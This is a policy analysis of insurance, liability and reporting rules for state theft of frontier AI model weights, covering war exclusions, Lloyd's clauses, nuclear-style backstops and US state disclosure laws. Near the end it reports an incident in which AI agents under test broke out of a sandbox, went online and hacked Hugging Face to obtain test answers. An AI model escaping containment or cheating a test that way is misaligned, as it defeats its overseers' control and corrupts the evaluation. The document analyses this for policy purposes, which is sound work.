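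### Help after the breach

Cyber insurers are better at helping after an attack than at preventing one. All nine underwriters in Woods and Moore's interviews thought services after a breach reduced losses. An insured company can call a hotline and get lawyers, technical investigators and public relations advisers, often at prices the insurer has already negotiated. Pain and Romanosky report that such crisis costs make up about 52% of spending on claims. By contrast, nearly a third of respondents in one survey did not know their policy included free help managing risk before an attack.

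This emphasis makes sense for a hospital that has to get its systems running again. It helps a developer whose weights have been copied much less, because investigators can find out how the thief got in but can't get the copy back. Some insurers see a similar problem with other stolen data. According to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026), the insurer Resilience called for more emphasis on prevention after a rise in attacks that only steal data.

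### Which attackers do these controls stop?

Insurers learn from claims, most of which result from crimes committed for money. The NAIC report describes ransomware as the most disruptive threat and says that fraud through hacked or faked business email causes a significant share of claims. In Resilience's own healthcare claims, tricks that exploit human error caused 88% of material losses in the first half of 2025, and ransomware and fraudulent bank transfers cost the most. Coalition found that attackers got in through a virtual private network, which staff use to connect from outside, in 45% of its 2024 ransomware claims, and through remote desktop software in 18%.

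The controls that insurers ask for suit these attacks. Multifactor login, prompt software fixes, staff training and backups make a company a harder target than its neighbours, so a criminal looking for easy money will often move on, but an intelligence service that wants a particular model won't. Multifactor login is also part of SL1, so an insurer that applied its usual conditions would mostly ask frontier developers for things they already have.

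Ordinary controls still help when a state looks for an easy way in, and an insurer that examined suppliers carefully might have spotted the weakness that Cathedral's agents used at Anthropic. But scans of a customer's own systems can miss its dependence on suppliers, and according to Woods and Moore, customers did not always have to disclose it.

None of the studies described here measures whether insurance reduces targeted espionage by states. The surveys cover budgets and products, and Marsh McLennan and Ning rely on claims or known incidents. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Insuring the Unseen*, points out that a theft nobody discovers produces no claim. Claims data therefore can't show whether a control prevents thefts that would go undiscovered. Insurers also lose no money on undiscovered thefts, so they would not face the pressure that ransomware created after 2019. Even when a theft is discovered,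 the insurer's losses may be small if the policy excludes state-backed attacks.

An insurer could inspect a frontier developer more closely than its ordinary customers. There are only a few such developers, and insurers have sometimes sent staff to inspect the premises and hardware of large corporate clients. But the inspectors would have no past claims from which to learn which defences keep out state attackers. They would have to rely on the judgment of security experts, many of whom learned their skills in intelligence agencies.

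## Would insurers cover a state's theft of a model, and could they be made to?

An insurer has a financial reason to learn which defences stop foreign intelligence services only if it must pay when those defences fail. In recent years insurers have tried to exclude the worst state-backed attacks from their policies. A lawsuit over an attack on a drug company shows why they could not rely on their old wording.

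### The fight over NotPetya

In 2017 hackers broke into a Ukrainian company that made accounting software and hid malicious code in its updates. On 27 June the code, known as NotPetya, began scrambling victims' files and demanding a ransom. It infected about 10,000 computers at the American drug company Merck within 90 seconds, and eventually more than 40,000. It spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, which the American and British governments later blamed for the attack.

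Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that covered every risk they did not specifically exclude. Its insurers refused to pay, citing a clause that excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, in peace or war. They argued that any act of ill will by a government was hostile. A New Jersey appeal court rejected this in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). It held that the clause required military action, that courts read exclusions narrowly, and that insurers must prove that an exclusion applies. The trial judge had also said that insurers knew about state-backed cyberattacks but had not changed the wording. Some insurers had already settled, leaving about $699 million in dispute. The rest settled in January 2024, the day before the state's Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

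The law firm Kennedys, writing for insurers in *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, thought the trial judge was wrong because the judge had relied mostly on cases older than the internet, and because the clause does not list bombs or rockets any more than it lists cyberattacks. Kennedys still advised insurers to add explicit cyber exclusions to their other policies, since more courts might rule the same way.

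An insurer would find it even harder to use the old wording against a developer whose weights a state had copied, because copying a file looks less like military action than NotPetya did. Many insurers outside the Lloyd's of London market still use wording close to a clause from before the Second World War, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026). The firm thinks an English court might not follow the American ruling.

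### What Lloyd's now requires

In August 2022 Lloyd's, a marketplace of separate insurers called syndicates, issued Bulletin Y5381. It required syndicates to exclude certain state-backed attacks from their standalone cyber policies, starting in March 2023. At a minimum, the exclusion must apply to attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Lloyd's was worried that many customers would claim at once, because a government may attack in order to disrupt another country.

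A second bulletin, Lloyd's *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), sorted the resulting clauses into types. The table lists the five main types. The last two columns apply Lloyd's descriptions to a state's theft of model weights.

| Type | State-backed attacks the clause excludes | Quiet theft in peacetime | Later use of the model to cripple a country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of them | No cover | No cover |
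| 2 | Any in a war, and any that significantly impair a state | Probably covered | No cover |
| 3 | Any in a war, and any that significantly impair a state, except for losses outside that state | Probably covered | No cover for losses in that country |
| 4 | As Type 3, but with cover for wartime attacks outside the warring states | Probably covered | No cover for losses in that country |
| 5 | Any in a war, and any that do broad damage to infrastructure and lead a state to respond with force | Covered | No cover if a state responds with force |

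Lloyd's has barred insurance policies with no adequate clause since July 2024 and Type 4 clauses since January 2025. The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body that publishes approved wordings, does not advise on whether they will be effective. In March 2026, Simmons & Simmons described the new exclusions as largely untested.

### One clause, applied to stolen weights

The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023) fits the description of Type 3. It removes cover for loss from a state's "cyber operation" if the operation is part of a war or the immediate preparation for one, or if it makes a country an "impacted state". A country is an impacted state if the operation has a major detrimental impact on its security or defence, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service such as health care or banking.

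Copying information counts as a cyber operation under this clause. The 2021 version, which Kennedys reproduces, listed disrupting, denying, degrading, manipulating and destroying information but not copying it, so it probably would not have applied to a theft of weights. The current definition also includes computer use by anyone acting at a state's direction, such as an employee whom a foreign government has bribed to copy the weights.

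If an intelligence service copied a model in peacetime and used it in secret, no hospital or bank would stop working, so the developer's policy would probably still pay for what it normally covers after a breach, such as investigators and lawyers. The insurer could argue that the theft badly damaged American security or defence, and might quote the developer's own warnings about what a rival could do with the model. This argument would be strongest for the most dangerous models. The developer could answer that a lost advantage is hard to measure and that courts read exclusions narrowly. No court has decided how serious the damage must be. Simmons & Simmons also ask how long an impairment has to last, since a country may restore its security quickly.

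If the same government then used the model to shut down hospitals and power stations across the United States, the insurer could refuse to cover claims against the developer, because they would arise from a cyber operation that had made the country an impacted state. Cover might survive if the attackers hit only one hospital. The clause therefore leaves the insurer paying for investigations and isolated attacks but not for a national disaster, so the insurer would gain little by pushing a developer to prevent one.

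A developer whose policy contained the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) would not be covered for even a quiet theft by a state, because the clause excludes any loss from a state's cyber operation. Frontier developers have not published the exclusions in their policies.

### Who has to prove that a state did it?

The insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies. Under Exclusion No. 4, the insurer and the policyholder consider whatever "objectively reasonable" evidence is available, which may include an official statement by the government of the country where the affected computers are. The 2021 version gave such statements more weight and allowed the insurer to pay nothing while it waited for one. The Lloyd's Market Association also publishes a 2023 version with no rules on attribution, which would leave the matter to the ordinary law of evidence.

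Merck's insurers hired consultants, who concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya. Merck disputed this, and the courts never had to decide the question. A theft of weights would probably be harder to attribute, because a careful spy leaves few traces and the best evidence may be classified. If nobody can establish whether the thief was a criminal gang or a government, the insurer cannot prove that its exclusion applies and has to pay.

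An insured developer has a reason to prefer not to know who stole its model, because it could lose its cover if evidence showed that a state was responsible. Governments, however, want its help in identifying the attacker. The developer's incentive is weak now because the available cover is small, but it would grow if insurers offered policies worth billions.

### What cover can developers buy?

American insurers are also removing AI risks from ordinary business policies. In April 2026 *The Information* reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and AIG, one of the companies that filed,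 has no current plans to use its exclusion.

Some of these exclusions would affect the family of the hospital patient described earlier. Since January 2026, a standard form has let insurers remove bodily injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies, as Rosanes explains in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Negligence law compensates these harms most readily. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The family's complaint would have to allege that the hackers used an AI model, so the developer's insurer could cite the complaint itself as grounds for applying that exclusion. Read literally, such broad wording might also affect the hospital's own liability insurance.

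Frontier developers have bought some cover written for AI. According to Dey's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits*, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another of the newspaper's sources put the figure significantly lower, and all of them agreed that it fell far short of the potential losses from the lawsuits OpenAI already faced. $300 million is 0.3% of the $100 billion of external harm in the earlier illustration. None of the reports indicates whether the policy covers stolen weights. Specialist AI insurers offer $25 million to $50 million per customer.

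OpenAI has also considered a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some risks. A captive can help a company organise its reserves, but the money comes from the same group, so it does little for victims if the group runs out of money. A captive would also find it hard to refuse its owner cover.

#### Why insurers hold back

Insurers commonly judge a new kind of risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in October 2025 and found that it failed three and only partly met five. Generative AI failed one because the largest possible loss is too big, and another because customers know far more than insurers about how they use AI. The CSIS paper lists the third as the frequency of losses in one passage and as their average size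 in another.

Theft by a state meets all of these criteria poorly. A stolen model could cause enormous losses, nobody knows how often such thefts happen, and developers keep their defences secret. Another of Berliner's criteria is that losses occur at random, whereas a government chooses its target and adapts to the defences it finds. Insurers normally limit their risk by covering many customers whose losses are unrelated, but a state with one stolen model could attack thousands of organisations at once, many of them customers of the same few insurers.

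Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risk. Small specialist policies have begun to appear without government help, which supports their view. But even with years of claims from criminal attacks to learn from, cyber insurers chose to exclude huge state-backed attacks. The AI insurance market could develop in the same way, with good cover for chatbots' mistakes but none for the acts of hostile governments.

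### Liability insurance pays only for liability

Even a policy with no exclusions would pay nothing to most victims of a stolen model, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If the hospital patient's family cannot show that the attackers used the developer's model, the developer owes them nothing. It also owes nothing to a country that loses a military advantage or, unless the law changes, to the factory that loses sales when a port closes.

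Insurance can fix one problem with liability, which is that a developer may be unable to pay for all the harm. If q, the chance that a theft ends in payment to victims, is 10%, the strictly liable developer with $50 billion from the earlier illustration values the $2 billion security programme at $1.5 billion when uninsured, and rejects it. If it instead has to hold $100 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay, the premium is $2 billion without the programme and $0.5 billion with it. The programme then saves the developer $1.5 billion in premiums and $0.75 billion in its own expected losses. The total of $2.25 billion exceeds the programme's cost, so it is now worth buying.

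This works only while q is between 8.3% and 16.7%, the two break-even values given earlier. Above that range the developer would have bought the programme without insurance, and below it the developer refuses even with insurance.

The calculation also assumes that the insurer can tell good security from bad. If it charges the same premium either way, the developer gains only the $0.75 billion reduction in its own losses. With q at 20%, this developer would buy the programme if uninsured, but not if fully insured at a flat premium. Insurance priced without regard to security could therefore make theft more likely.

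Liability insurers also pay to defend lawsuits, which is sometimes a cheaper way to cut claims than preventing harm. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes cyber insurers supplying lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that hired them, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The company then learns less about how the intruder got in. Trout proposes that lawmakers require more transparency and make developers liable without proof of fault for certain catastrophes. Insurers would then have less to gain from legal manoeuvres, although lawyers could still dispute which model the attackers had used.

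### Making developers buy insurance

Machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory cover for certain uses of AI, together with strict liability for some harms. A law could also forbid insurers to exclude attacks by states, but on its own this would probably lead them to raise prices sharply or stop selling cover. After losing $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers quickly restricted or withdrew terrorism cover. Congress then passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires commercial insurers to offer it. This was possible only because the government agreed to share the largest losses.

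The most detailed case for compulsion is *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025). Cristian Trout is a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, though he did the research before joining and without the company's money. He accepts that insurance makes customers less careful by default, but argues that it reduces harm overall when customers would otherwise have been much too careless and the insurer works hard to make them more careful. He thinks frontier developers meet the first condition because they are racing for customers, could not pay for a catastrophe, and bear the full cost of safety research that also helps their rivals.

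To meet the second condition, he recommends a narrow requirement that developers insure the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and not solely through their own captives. Ideally, they would set up a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. Competition weakened ordinary cyber insurance because insurers relaxed their demands to win customers, and a single insurer covering all frontier developers would not have to do that. Members would also have a reason to insist on better protection, because a theft from any one of them would cost all the others money. If developers refused to form a mutual, the government could require insurers to create a joint company to provide the cover.

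Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power, where insurers inspect plants, rate their safety and model accidents. In the 1970s they estimated that serious incidents would happen about once in 400 years of reactor operation, which proved to be roughly the right order of magnitude. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Critical safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%, but the insurers deserve only part of the credit, because a federal regulator licenses and inspects the same plants. The insurers' estimate also concerned equipment failures and human error, which do not adapt to operators' precautions.

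A mutual would face practical difficulties with state attackers. Its inspectors would have to learn the weak points of every leading developer, which would make the mutual a target for the same intelligence services. Its members are direct competitors and might not want to reveal their weaknesses to each other's representatives on the board. American law shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law, as Trout notes, but does not let a mutual arbitrarily exclude a company. The mutual could still charge a badly protected member more if its experts could estimate how much more likely a theft was.

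#### Insurers as a source of standards

Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue more broadly in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers have repeatedly made new technologies safer by writing standards, paying for research and auditing customers. America's first mutual fire insurer, which Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick. Insurers later funded Underwriters' Laboratories, which certifies electrical products, and an institute whose crash tests influenced car design. All three have ties to AIUC, which hopes to do the same for AI and would profit if it succeeded.

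The examples are real, but fires and car crashes are easier to learn from than espionage because they happen every year, are visible to everyone, and, in the case of fires, don't adapt to get around building codes. Trout adds elsewhere that a company insuring a whole neighbourhood gains whenever one owner makes a house safer, because fire is then less likely to spread. If a model is stolen, the neighbours are hospitals, utilities and other victims. Their insurers would benefit from better security at a frontier developer, but they have no contract with the developer that would let them demand it.

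The more modest claim is that smaller AI companies buy insurance to win cautious business customers, and that insurers can make safeguards a condition of cover. This is more convincing. But business customers want protection from an AI product that malfunctions or leaks their data. They have much less reason to ask whether a foreign government could copy the weights, since the product would still work after a theft.

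### Selling the risk to investors

Developers might bypass insurers by issuing catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens. Insurers have long used such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), an article in AI Frontiers, proposes them for AI.

A developer would set up a separate company to hold the investors' money in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a fee, called a coupon, which serves as an insurance premium. If an agreed disaster occurred, the money would help pay for the damage. Part of the coupon would depend on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so a riskier company would pay more. Regulators could also require a minimum amount of bond cover for a licence.

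The proposal estimates the size of this market by assuming that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would demand an extra four to six times that for taking the risk, which makes the coupon 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, this might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

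These sums are far too small to influence security against states. A developer whose rating improved enough to cut its coupon to zero would save $10 million a year, compared with $2 billion for the programme in the illustration. Raising the cover would also be difficult. If the yearly risk of a payout were 20%, the same formula would give a coupon of 100% to 140%, at least as much as the bond could ever pay out. The article notes that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest that investors see more risk than developers admit.

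The bonds could add a simpler condition for payment. AI Frontiers considers bonds that pay out when a court awards damages, when an industry's total losses pass a threshold, or when some measurable event occurs. A confirmed theft of weights could be that measurable event. The money would then become available without victims having to prove which model had hurt them, although somebody would still have to discover the theft. The developer, which would be paying for the cover, would finally gain something from reporting the theft.

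Investors might worry that a developer could become careless once it had sold the risk to bondholders, and that a confirmed theft could come when AI shares were falling, so that they lost money on both the bonds and the shares. They would also need an index that measured protection against intelligence services. The evaluation groups that AI Frontiers names as a starting point mostly test how models behave, which reveals little about whether a spy could copy them.

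### How the nuclear scheme works

Most proposals for insuring AI catastrophes refer to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would not cover reactors at a price electricity companies could pay, so Congress capped the companies' liability and arranged for others to share the cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the current figures in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025).

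| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pool of private insurers, from yearly premiums | $500 million per site |
| 2 | All reactor owners, after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge | All reactor owners, if a court finds that the first two layers may not be enough | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Beyond that | Congress decides whether to provide more relief | No fixed sum |

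The private layer cost an average reactor site only about $1.5 million in premiums in 2025. Reactor owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident happens, and then they share the bill wherever it occurred. The law charges every reactor above a certain size equally (Congressional Research Service, 2025). For the last layer, Congress has promised only to consider what is needed, although people often describe it as a government guarantee, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) does.

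Claims have never come close to reaching the upper layers. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers had $140 million available and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They helped evacuated families with living expenses within days, though the litigation didn't end until 2003. Congress has extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

#### Theft, sabotage and war

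The NRC lists theft and sabotage among the causes of accidents that the Price-Anderson scheme covers. But the Atomic Energy Act, which includes Price-Anderson, excludes claims "arising out of an act of war" from the liability that the scheme pays for. If legislators copied this exclusion for AI, secret theft by a foreign intelligence service would probably still be covered, since governments have long treated spying as something short of war. A later attack using the stolen model might not be covered. Legal scholars who supported Merck told the New Jersey court that the American government had been careful not to broaden its legal definition of war to include cyberattacks. That narrow definition would help victims, unless an attack killed so many people that the government changed it.

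Legislators could avoid years of litigation by naming state theft of weights as a covered event, whatever happened afterwards. CSIS uses the Merck dispute to argue similarly that any AI scheme would need to define the kind of failure covered, set a threshold for losses, and name an official to decide whether an event qualifies. For theft, that official would need access to intelligence. The government might also hesitate to certify a theft publicly if that would reveal how it knew.

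CSIS argues that the nuclear model fits AI badly in general, because reactors are few and stand in known places, whereas AI models run inside countless businesses and one defect could cause losses in all of them. Theft of weights is much closer to the nuclear case than other AI risks are. A few companies hold the most capable models, the government knows who they are, and each stores the original weights in a limited number of places. But a reactor accident happens at the reactor, where its cause is plain to see, while a stolen model can do damage anywhere.

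### Would a government backstop weaken security?

It could, depending on who pays first. CSIS describes an outline by a group of insurers and AI researchers for an AI version of Price-Anderson, in which private insurance would cover about the first $500 million of losses and an industry fund in the low tens of billions would cover losses above that. The illustration can be adapted to this scheme by assuming that five developers contribute equally to a $20 billion fund, the government pays the remaining $79.5 billion, and every victim is paid without having to prove fault.

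With the backstop, a developer that suffers a theft loses its own $5 billion and its $4 billion share of the fund, and eventually pays for the insured $500 million through higher premiums. A $2 billion programme that cuts the risk by 15 percentage points is worth 15% of that $9.5 billion to the developer, or about $1.4 billion, so the developer rejects it. Under strict liability without a backstop, the programme would be worth $8.25 billion to the developer if every theft led to payment. The backstop would compensate victims more reliably but remove most of the developer's financial incentive to prevent the harm.

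The other four developers would also lose $4 billion each. For the five together, the programme is worth about $3.8 billion, so they would gain by making the vulnerable company buy it. A mutual with the power to set conditions could make a real difference here, but only if at least about 41% of thefts led to payment. Below that, the programme would not be worth its cost even to the whole industry. A scheme that pays victims only after they prove which model the attackers used would almost certainly fall below that threshold.

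Other designs would leave developers with a stronger incentive to prevent theft. The robbed developer could have to pay much more than the others before the industry fund contributed, or the government could charge each developer for the risk it takes on. In the illustration, a fair charge for the government's layer would be $15.9 billion without the programme and about $4 billion with it, and the difference is more than enough to make the programme worth buying. Such a charge is the tax on expected harm described earlier, and it has the same problem, because officials would have to estimate each company's risk of theft.

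The group whose proposal CSIS describes warned that the 2002 terrorism insurance act works in practice as a subsidy, and cited evidence that it has made insured parties less careful. The CSIS paper therefore prefers Price-Anderson's layered coverage and recommends that Congress prepare a backstop but delay it until there is better data on AI losses. Waiting is sensible for most AI risks, but data on secret thefts might never arrive, because contributors to a voluntary incident database can't report thefts they haven't noticed.

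Even if the government refused to create a backstop, developers might not bear the full cost of a theft. If a stolen model caused a national disaster, the government would be under great pressure to help the victims, and perhaps to rescue a developer that the military or much of the economy relied on. Expecting this help can make developers careless, a problem economists call charity hazard. Trout counts it among the distortions that insurance might correct. A formal backstop at least lets the government ask for something in return before a disaster, while developers still need its promise of support.

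*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which AIUC wrote with insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, suggests that governments could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of models. Intelligence agencies could likewise test a developer's security by attacking its systems as a foreign service would, then give insurers a grade. That would give insurers information about state attackers that their claims records can't provide. Congress could then limit the backstop to developers with an adequate grade. If the law also required every frontier developer to have the cover, none could operate without passing the government's test, and the insurance would become a way to enforce a security mandate.

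## What must developers disclose about their security and about thefts?

A government that doesn't test a developer's defences itself can instead require the developer to disclose its security practices or report incidents. The first duty applies all the time, and the second only once the company finds that something has gone wrong. Customers, investors and foreign intelligence services can all read a published security policy, so developers have to leave out whatever would help an attacker. A confidential report to an authority can be more detailed, but only officials can respond to it.

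Most of the American rules written specifically for frontier developers are state laws from 2025 and 2026. Every state also has an older data breach law, but these laws protect personal information, not model weights. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure may apply to some developers, depending on which companies the government's rules cover.

### OpenAI's breach of 2023

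Before the state laws existed, a developer that was hacked could mostly decide whom to tell. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024, when the *New York Times* reported the breach.

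Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He has said that the memo contributed to his dismissal, but the company denies that it did. OpenAI had also decided on its own who the hacker was, although intelligence agencies might have had evidence that it lacked.

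### What developers must publish

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the main publication duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it handles ten topics, including how it keeps insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights". This phrase is most naturally read to include the weights of a model that the developer sells as an online service, since it has not released the file itself.

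New York and Illinois have copied most of this. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, covers the same topic but requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, is a different bill from the similarly named immunity bill described earlier. It also takes effect in January 2027, but developers need not publish a framework until January 2028.

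None of the three laws sets a minimum level of protection. A developer could comply by describing SL2 defences in its framework, provided it had them. But a developer that breaks its published framework can be fined, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for developers' staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A developer that wants weaker defences can change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if the change is material. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

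Developers may redact whatever they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. California's law doesn't require them to send that version to anyone. In Illinois, outside auditors will be able to read it from 2028.

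These redactions are reasonable, since details of how a company guards its weights would help a foreign intelligence service plan a theft. But they limit what a reader can learn about defences against states. A developer can safely announce that it stores its weights on isolated machines, but not what part of that arrangement is unfinished, which is what someone comparing two developers would most like to know.

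### When a theft counts as an incident

The three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
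- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The injury condition applies to the whole of the first category. If an intelligence service copies a developer's most capable model and uses it in secret, the developer does not have to report the theft under that category, even if it discovers the theft the same day and knows who did it.

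The second category adds little. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. State hackers who directed a stolen model themselves would be providing human oversight, so they could do $5 billion of damage to banks and ports without physically hurting anyone, and the theft would still not be reportable.

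Suppose instead that the stolen model helps hackers shut down the hospital in the earlier example, and a patient dies. The theft now qualifies as a critical safety incident. But the developer would have to connect the death to its stolen model before it knew that it had anything to report, and it has no logs of what the thief does with the copy. The authorities would probably hear about the attack from the hospital before they heard about the theft from the developer.

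The laws set a faster rule for emergencies. A developer that discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The rule doesn't cover a theft that merely threatens lives, because a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if someone has already been hurt.

#### Deadlines, recipients and fines

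| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding that an incident has happened or having good reason to believe so | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that an incident has happened |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
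| Yearly anonymised summary from | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York and Illinois give developers less time to report an incident than California does, and the reporting period also starts earlier. It starts once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, whereas a Californian developer could spend weeks deciding whether it had "discovered" one.

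All frontier developers must report incidents, whatever their revenue, but the fines in all three states apply only to large developers. A start-up with a very capable model and few customers must therefore report incidents but faces no fine under these laws if it fails to. Developers do not have to report incidents with models trained using less than the threshold amount of computing power, though California and Illinois encourage them to.

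The reports are confidential and exempt from public records laws. The public is guaranteed only a yearly summary that omits names and anything that might compromise security. State officials may share reports with the federal government but do not have to. This is an odd arrangement for thefts by a foreign power, since the FBI and the intelligence agencies are best able to investigate such thefts.

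The fines are also small compared with what a report might cost the developer. In the earlier illustration, evidence that raised the chance of paying victims from 5% to 15% added $10 billion to the developer's expected payments for each theft, which is 10,000 times California's maximum fine. The fine itself would do little to persuade a company tempted to stay silent, but most large companies obey reporting laws for other reasons, including the risk that a former employee will reveal what they hid.

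Employees can sometimes report things that their company does not have to. California protects staff responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. For this purpose the law defines theft of weights more broadly, to include thefts that only damage property. A security engineer who had good reason to think that a concealed theft could lead to mass deaths could probably use this protection, even if the theft had not yet hurt anyone. Illinois has similar protections.

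### The breach of Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 drew attention to how little these laws cover. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the fullest legal account. Mackenzie Arnold also wrote the Senate statement on stolen weights described earlier.

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems without human direction. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own laboratory, where researchers had been testing how well agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could hack. The researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and hacked Hugging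 Face to get the test answers.

Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so three of the four categories could not apply. Only the deception category remained, and Arnold and Llerena examine each of its requirements. The agents got around restrictions and used stolen answers, which could count as deceiving OpenAI. But they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and OpenAI's account did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exception for tests designed to provoke an attack on a real company arguably did not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking skill on a set task. The last requirement, that the event showed materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet, because the attack did modest damage, far short of mass casualties. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under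 any of the three laws, two of which had not yet taken effect.

They object that the definition requires a developer to establish facts that a report is supposed to help officials find out. It may take an investigation to tell whether an event involved real deception or points to a greater danger. The injury condition for stolen weights has the same fault, since officials would most want to know about a theft while there is still time to warn possible victims.

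Even a mandatory report would have contained little information. California's form requires the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena list what an official would need to know, including how OpenAI noticed the breach, how long that took, whether similar events had happened before, and how soon the company warned the people affected. Almost all of these questions would also apply to a theft of weights.

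They recommend that developers report model theft and loss of control even when no harm has followed, and that an agency have the power to investigate and to adjust the reporting categories over time. To limit the burden, developers could send a simple notice first and a full report once they had dealt with the problem, and the law could let them anonymise and combine their reports. They also want agencies to share reports with the people who can use them, since states often lack the expertise and authority to handle national security matters.

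A developer might object that a broad duty to report would flood officials with minor events. This concern is fair for odd model behaviour, which is common in testing, but much weaker for stolen weights, since only a few companies hold frontier models and a confirmed theft from any of them would be a major event.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's rules, on their most natural reading, already cover thefts that cause no injury. Independent experts prepared the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to help providers of general-purpose AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

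Signatories to the code must report a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes the exfiltration of model weights, within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that their model was involved. The code defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of the weights or associated assets from secure storage by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor, so an intruder who opened the file without copying it would count. Reports go to the European AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities.

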